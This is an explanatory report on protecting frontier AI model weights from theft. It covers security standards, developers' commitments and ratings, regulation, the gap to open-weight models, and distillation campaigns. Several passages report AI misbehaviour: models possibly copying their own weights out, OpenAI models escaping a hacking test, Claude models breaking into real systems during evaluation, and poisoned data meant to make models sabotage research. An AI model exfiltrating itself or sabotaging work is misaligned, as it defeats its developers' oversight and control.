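The most detailed plan so far is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on what a company can't arrange at short notice, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and a staff vetting programme.

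The draft is written mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company gets more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it can keep the model on a network with no outside connection. That avoids much of the difficulty with public services, but a company that wanted to sell access to the same model would still have to solve it.

The isolated network contains smaller, more restricted areas called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only programs that have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature can run there, and nobody can develop code inside. AI models can run research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. If someone breaks into an enclave, a physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights from leaving.

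These rules could make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the data exchanged during training may exceed the limit. Staff would then have to carry the data between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day. They are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with encryption devices from two suppliers in series.

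They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Its authors call this the strongest version of government clearance the private sector can achieve, but a company may still need new legal powers or information from the government.

Incoming data is another unsolved problem. Training data might contain material planted to make the model sabotage research or help a thief. The draft would hold all outside data in a separate area until it passed screening, but concedes that current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

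The model may also try to copy its own weights to an outside system, which the draft treats as a form of insider threat. This has seemed less unlikely since OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026. Many of the defences against states would also help here, but the first draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

Even a finished SL5 system would be hard to test. No company can hire 1,000 people with secret skills and give them a billion dollars and several years to attack it. Its owners would have to rely on tests of its parts and on the judgement of people who know what states can do, many of whom can't disclose how they know it.

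### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival can try to steal the methods behind a model instead of its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a company with methods two years ahead of its rival's would need about an eighth as much computing power to reach the same level.

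A file of weights is large and can stay on a few guarded servers, whereas an idea may exist in code, slides, messages and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short enough to explain in a conversation, so a limit on outgoing data cannot stop an engineer from revealing a new training method.

After consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of stealing insights. Most come from the earlier work on weights, but six are new, including drawing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and the risk from former employees. The experts considered several feasible even for an OC1 attacker, because these rely more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could also reveal a secret method to an employee who wasn't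 supposed to know it.

The main defence is to divide secrets into compartments, so that no one person can reveal them all. At the second of five security levels, teams do this informally by sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. By the fourth level, encryption separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and employees may face travel restrictions or have to live on site.

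Such rules would hurt research more than equally strict rules about weights. A researcher can often work without direct access to a model's weights but may need to combine ideas from several teams. The experts largely agreed that stopping the strongest states would require a high level of protection, and that this would be very burdensome. They disagreed about when an idea was valuable enough to justify the burden, since some ideas lose their value within weeks, when another company discovers them.

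Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The danger of stolen methods therefore comes mainly from states and rival companies, because a novice who wanted help with a known weapon would gain very little from a better way to train a model.

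## How much protection developers promise, and how much they have

A developer's security should stop the strongest thief who is likely to try to steal the model and whose possession of it would cause the harm in question, but it doesn't have to stop everyone. If the concern is known weapons, that mainly means stopping criminals and employees who might sell or publish the model. If the concern is automated AI research, it means stopping the intelligence service of a leading state.

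### Matching security to thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy follows this rule by listing what the company plans to do at each threshold separately from what it recommends for every developer.

| Threshold | Security recommended for all developers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help to novices with known weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates and outside applications | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
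| Help to well-resourced teams with novel weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| Automated AI research | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest level of access | Research projects on much stronger security, and central records of all critical development work |

SL4, RAND's level for stopping most standard operations by leading states, appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic does not promise to reach it.

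Even SL4 looks low for the automated research threshold. RAND designed SL4 to withstand a leading state's routine operations, and SL5 to withstand its top-priority ones. A state that expected a stolen model to double its rate of progress would presumably make the theft one of its top priorities. Anthropic also writes that security at this threshold should match the strongest plausible attackers, which seems to call for more than SL4.

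The required level of security also depends on politics, because Anthropic would not count actors under a credible common safety regime as threats to one another's weights. If the United States and China both accepted such a regime, the strongest remaining thief might be a state with far fewer hackers, and a lower level might be enough. But a government can leave an agreement in a day, and a developer that had relaxed its defences would then be exposed for the years it takes to produce secure chips and buildings.

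### What ASL-3 security leaves out

Anthropic described ASL-3 security most fully in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company aimed to protect weights from politically motivated hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff in security and related work.

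The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of attacks. It also excluded roughly ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic justified these exclusions by saying it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. That is reasonable if a state keeps its stolen copy to itself, but it does not account for the chance that the state loses the copy or gives it to a proxy.

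Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding more insiders from the attackers the standard covers. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every insider whom a state had compromised and every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The label is misleading, because it includes engineers of ordinary skill who are allowed to request access.

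Critics objected to the timing because a standard is worth less if a company can relax it just before having to meet it. They also complained that nobody outside the company could tell how many people the exclusion covered. Some readers took it to mean 50 to 100 people, while others thought it might include thousands if technicians and executives at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models also had access to the relevant systems. Defenders replied that well-built cloud hardware prevents the provider's staff from accessing customers' data, even if they have physical access to the machines.

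The number of people with access to the weights greatly affects the risk of a leak. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1 per cent with 100 people and 22 per cent with 2,500.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the weapons danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely to cause that than a theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not affect the risk much. Second, on automated research, Anthropic was mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage its work from within, which doesn't require stealing weights.

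The comparison with jailbreaks is partly fair, because many more people can look for a jailbreak than can steal a model's weights. But a developer can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, while a single employee can publish the weights and make them permanently available. The two best-known leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, probably both began with someone who had legitimate access, so the small number of insiders is a poor reason to leave them out.

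The second reason has aged badly, since Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for automated research cover both theft by the most powerful states and malicious insiders.

### What other developers promise

Anthropic's rivals also tie security to capability thresholds, though few specify what kind of attacker they mean to stop. The table uses the same policy versions as the earlier comparison of thresholds and adds the August 2025 risk framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

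| Developer | Security for dangerous help with weapons | Security for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About SL2 | About SL3 if AI greatly speeds up research, SL4 if it can replace whole teams |
| OpenAI | A list of controls for High models, such as limited access and outside audits; nothing yet specified for Critical | The same |
| Meta | Access only for a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft | No threshold |
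| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated non-state thief | No separate level |

Google DeepMind is the only one of these four to use RAND's levels. It chose SL2 for biological weapons, which is close to Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons because RAND meant SL2 to stop opportunistic professionals. SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders, so a company could meet either recommendation and still lose its model to the thieves most likely to sell it.

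OpenAI's list is longer than Google DeepMind's but harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a company limits access to its weights, but that doesn't show whether the limits would stop a gang or a spy. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Almost any level of security could meet that condition, as long as something better would have cost too much. xAI's wording is the simplest and perhaps the best, because it identifies the attacker, but it gives no way to test whether the company has succeeded.

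Stelling, Murray and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. One gap in almost all the frameworks was that they did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept. Without such a figure it is hard to set a measurable target for security. Testers could assess whether a company had kept the yearly chance of a criminal group stealing its weights to 1 per cent or less, but a company that promises "appropriate" controls can always claim to have them.

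### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both Anthropic and OpenAI at SL3 or slightly below it. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them. The accounts of the report do not identify who carried out the assessments or how, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain.

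Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She considers that well below what it would take to stop a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in the same article that the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

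Anthropic's own description of its defences makes the rating plausible. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the most access, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies newspapers quoted. According to Protothema, a Greek news site, Anthropic said that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required companies and governments to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli site ynet reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model, moved dozens of employees to security work, and placed strict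 limits on the computers used for development. Ynet also notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

According to rud.is's summary of the weight security appendix in Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic wrote that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

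It also expected the task to get harder. Each new data centre adds places to attack, and the companies that supply computing power differ in how well they protect it. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models through normal accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The appendix lists ten controls, including a limit on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can reach the weights, a ban on unapproved software, and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but its public version leaves out the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls. Anthropic has good reason to hide weak points from thieves, but outsiders can't tell whether a rule such as two-person approval has exceptions.

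The same report describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a digital key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which had not been released to the public, for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the models but did not reach the weights, so this was closer to misuse of a hosted model than to theft. Still, getting this access did not require the resources of an intelligence service.

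The gap between the security Anthropic recommends and the security it has became more pressing in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at that threshold, but less than four weeks later the newspapers reported that it was at SL3 or just below.

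### Anthropic's security work in 2026

Anthropic has spent much of the year trying to catch up on security. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves and the company now had too many AI agents of its own for its old access controls.

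Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customers' data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it. RAND had recommended most of these measures two years earlier and thought companies could carry them out within about a year. The company needed an emergency effort to carry them out in 2026, which suggests that developers easily put off routine security work in favor of new products.

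In this effort, Anthropic also concentrated on its own systems and paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were running without hacking safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment, and they reached those systems through an internet connection left open by mistake. No one stole any weights, but the incidents showed that a model can end up outside the developer's protection during ordinary testing.

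Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets longer-term public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as firm promises. The main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also writes there that its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for the main security goal is several months later.

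Anthropic also wanted to find out how extreme security would affect everyday work. It built test versions of its main systems as if they were cut off from outside networks, and ran typical tasks on them to measure the loss of productivity. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Most of the effort had gone into these tests, and Anthropic had not focused on matching physical security, so breaking in physically might still have been easier than hacking in.

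On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

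Mathur also reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 further employees, including senior technical leaders, were moving to safety work. Anthropic had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, partly written by Claude. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

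The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret, because most such problems are probably minor but a thief needs only one serious problem. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. If he is right, a rival that has not searched as thoroughly probably has thousands of similar problems it doesn't know about.

### What stronger security costs

A major drawback of stronger security is that it delays developers. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of that length.

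Theft of the finished model could wipe out a developer's whole lead. Counting only the effect on the lead, and assuming the thief has enough chips to use the model fully, a six-week delay to improve security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by at least about 12 percentage points for a 12-month lead, or 23 points for a six-month lead. Those are large reductions to achieve in six weeks. The case for the delay is stronger if the improvements also protect later models, or if the extra time makes the model safer.

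Security measures also make it harder for staff to work together. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article from July 2025, describes how OpenAI restricted access to its secrets. While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, employees on the project had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, required fingerprint scans for some rooms, and blocked internet connections that nobody had expressly approved. Such rules prevent leaks, but they also keep researchers from overhearing that a colleague has already solved a problem they are working on.

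A competitor that skips these protections can move faster, and it can also undo much of the public benefit of another company's security. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to a state this year. The chance that at least one loses them is 67 per cent. If one company cuts its chance to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to 60 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to 10 per cent.

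In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promises with recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that it should not leave the lead to less careful rivals. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier, writing that its recommended security levels would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

The argument is weaker for security than for other safeguards, because a company that protects its weights also protects its own investment, even if its rivals do nothing. It is weakest for a company with a clear lead, because if only one model is capable enough to cause the harm, that model's security is nearly all that matters.

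If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors if there is strong evidence that all of those with such models have contained the risk. Neither condition will hold often. Leading companies are a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead is unlikely, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If a competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

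Some critics reject the strategy behind these conditions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race, and that its example is far from adequate. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Experience with ASL-3 partly supports both the critics and the company. Anthropic credits its earlier, firmer policy with forcing it to build the ASL-3 protections, which is an argument for binding promises. But it also rewrote part of the security standard days before applying it. A promise that a company can change on its own may bind it only until the promise becomes hard to keep.

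### What the law requires

Laws could remove the advantage of skipping security, but current laws leave the most important choice to the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

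A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others the company expects. This is the matching rule in legal form, although the company decides how strong an attacker to expect. An insider exclusion as broad as Anthropic's seems to fit the code poorly. Signatories must also report a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since guarding it would achieve little.

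California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report a theft of weights only if it has led to death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model and was quietly using it.

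The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 called for security that would reduce the risk from attackers, including sophisticated ones. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, though New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The act takes effect in January 2027.

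thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one text and work from another. The separation has an innocent explanation, since the legal definitions differ from the company's own. But Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 is not in the document that a Californian court could enforce.

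Governments could go further by requiring specific levels of security at specific capability thresholds, and by making companies report every theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt. Amodei has proposed that companies assess their security before training a new model, and that regulators be able to block training or release if the risk is unacceptable. These rules would apply to his competitors as well as Anthropic, which would address the company's main objection to binding itself alone.

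Some help can come only from governments. Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies need classified assessments of the threats they face and access to specialised security expertise. An intelligence agency could also test a company's defences with methods that no private tester has. The agency would then know where the defences were weak, so a foreign company, or an American one in a dispute with its own government, might hesitate to accept that kind of help.

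## Whether open models and copying through queries make theft protection pointless

A misuser needs only one way to get a capable model and will presumably choose the easiest. Breaking into a well-guarded company is expensive and could lead to prison, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model for free. If the open model is almost as good as the company's, or if another company has copied the guarded model by training on its answers, then spending heavily on weight security blocks a route that few misusers would have taken.

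Uren (2026) made a version of this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, when Anthropic was giving only selected users access to Mythos Preview. He agreed with the Five Eyes agencies that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer, because freely available models had caught up. Most measurements from 2026, however, show these models several months behind.

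### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects such comparisons, some of them based on an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, then a newer model from another Chinese company in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gives the latest hacking figure.

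| Measured by | Field | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
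| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, though it may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, presumably because some models were trained on the public questions.

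A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports tests of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. On a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so about 20 times.

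Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete attacks by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's figure is less dramatic. Counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, it puts the model at the level that leading models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

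The evidence for biology is less exact. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes the abilities of several open-weight models as "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Her team found it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 per cent and Mythos Preview at 93, but a test can't show much of a gap when every model scores about 90. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is better evidence about the model's safeguards than about its knowledge.

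### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose a closed developer completes a model with a new dangerous ability on 1 January, and an open developer publishes an equally capable model on 1 July. With perfect security, the public gets the ability on 1 July. If a thief would otherwise have published the closed model on 1 January, security has delayed public access by six months, the longest possible delay in this case. If the thief would have needed until 1 April, the delay is three months. If the thief would have needed until August, security has not delayed public access at all, because the open model was published first.

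The average benefit is smaller still, because a model with weaker security might not have leaked. If weaker security meant a 10 per cent chance of a leak during the six months, equally likely on any day, perfect security would delay public access by only nine days on average.

Nine days may still be worth a lot. The model in Righetti's scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 1,000 a month. A 10 per cent chance of three extra months of public access would therefore add 300 expected deaths. Righetti valued the 12,000 at about $100 billion, so preventing 300 is worth about $2.5 billion, enough to pay 5,000 security engineers $500,000 each for a year. His estimates are so uncertain that the $2.5 billion figure could easily be ten times too high or too low.

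If models keep improving and the gap stays at six months, defenders get six months' notice of each new ability.

Hacking provides a real example of what defenders can do with extra time. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues describe this early access as a head start over attackers. It lasted about four months, from April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August.

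But a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. Software companies therefore need to use some of the time to deliver fixes faster.

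Defenders can do less in six months in biology than in software. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but a government that wants every DNA supplier to check its customers may need years to pass the law and enforce it. RAND recommends checking orders for synthetic DNA, detecting misuse early, and preparing to respond quickly to an attack and trace who was behind it. Six months might be enough to finish such work if it is already under way, but probably not if it hasn't begun.

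Protecting a closed model's weights delays misuse for longer if open developers are careful too. An open model may match a closed one in general ability after six months but still contain little information about dangerous pathogens, because its developer removed that material from the training data. If this held back the dangerous ability for another year, guarding the closed model could delay public access to it by up to 18 months instead of six. However, the length of the delay depends on the least careful open developer, because someone seeking to cause harm can choose whichever model is most useful. A skilled user might also restore the missing knowledge by training the model further.

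Developers can also decide not to publish their best models. Meta and Alibaba have released weights before, but Epoch AI's data lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through the companies' own services. The motive may well have been commercial. If the few companies that still publish leading models did the same, the gap between open and closed models would widen, and protecting weights from theft would matter more.

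### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A company sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

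The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning, because a student model that reasons better improves at nearly every task. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model could help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contained little about those subjects, which also makes filtering the training data less reliable. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

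A student is an incomplete copy of the teacher because it learns only from the answers the company collects, and the teacher's filters block some of the most dangerous ones. The company also needs a fairly good model to start with and the chips and engineers to train it. A thief who takes the weights gets everything the teacher can do, including what the filters blocked, without training anything. Distillation also requires repeated access to the developer's service, which gives the developer a chance to notice and stop it.

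According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's misuse filters spoiled the results. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Filters against misuse can therefore help stop rivals from copying a model's abilities, though the rivals may turn to another model.

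According to US agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data it got from Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, one of the strongest models in existence, but Moonshot's data came through filters that hold back much of the model's hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on hacking tests.

The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, the operators made nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If each answer contained 1,000 words, they would have collected about 900 gigabytes of text, nearly as much data as the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. A limit on outgoing data might stop a thief from taking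 the model file, but it can't stop distillation from a public service, which has to send out answers.

### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and believe it makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

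Anthropic's count for Alibaba alone suggests that "millions" is an understatement. The advisory also appears to be wrong in listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, because Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025. This doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

China had rejected a similar accusation in the spring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an April memo in which the White House made the charge, and PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander". The denial predates both the advisory and Anthropic's September report, which describes the accounts and methods involved in some detail. Outsiders can't inspect the records behind either document.

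American companies have also used the technique on one another. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on output from OpenAI models.

The agencies want developers to check customers' identities more carefully and watch for accounts that run day and night. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also suggest giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest heavy user might then pay for the best model and unknowingly get a worse one.

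If distillation speeds up open models as much as the agencies believe, preventing it would widen the gap between open and closed models. Weight security could then delay public access by an extra month for every month added to the gap. Safeguards on hosted models can sometimes be bypassed, as RAND's Guerra points out, so weight security and safeguards against misuse each achieve much less without the other.

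### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose five companies each have a model that would raise a novice's chance of making a known weapon from 1 to 6 per cent, and he can use all five without safeguards. If any one model were removed, his chance would still be 6 per cent. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no marginal risk, although the five together add five percentage points.

A company that judges itself by absolute risk compares the novice's chance with what it would be if none of the models existed. It therefore counts the full increase of five percentage points and pays for security and filters. But if the other four companies do nothing, his chance remains 6 per cent, and the careful company has accepted delays and lost customers for almost no public benefit. Both ways of judging risk are accurate, but this one can lead a company to make a sacrifice that achieves little,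 while the other gives no company a reason to act.

Part of the dispute is about which other models a company should compare its own with when deciding how much security it needs. A rival's hosted model is a poor justification for weak security because the rival can still refuse a request or close an account, whereas nobody can withdraw an equally capable open model. Compared only with open models, a company's newest model may add a great deal of risk for its first six months and very little afterwards. Companies could then guard their newest models strictly and relax security for older ones. The EU's code already allows something like this by exempting models less capable than one that anyone can download.

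Under this compromise, each new open model raises the baseline for the next, so small steps can again add up to a large rise in risk. Measuring every open release against a fixed year's baseline, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in some of their thresholds, would show the total increase, but developers who publish weights would have to agree to this or governments would have to require it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk apparently do not cover open models so far.

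### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open models think publishing weights makes the world safer as well as richer. A hospital or a government can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its own work and rely on it without the risk that a company will change or withdraw it. AISI acknowledges all these benefits and adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

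Open models also push leading companies to lower their prices. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A university or small business may be able to afford only the cheaper models. Without open models, a few companies would decide who could use advanced AI and on what terms, which is itself a danger if governments and large companies might also misuse it.

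In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Some signatories profit from open models, for instance by selling the chips that run them, although Google also sells access to closed models.

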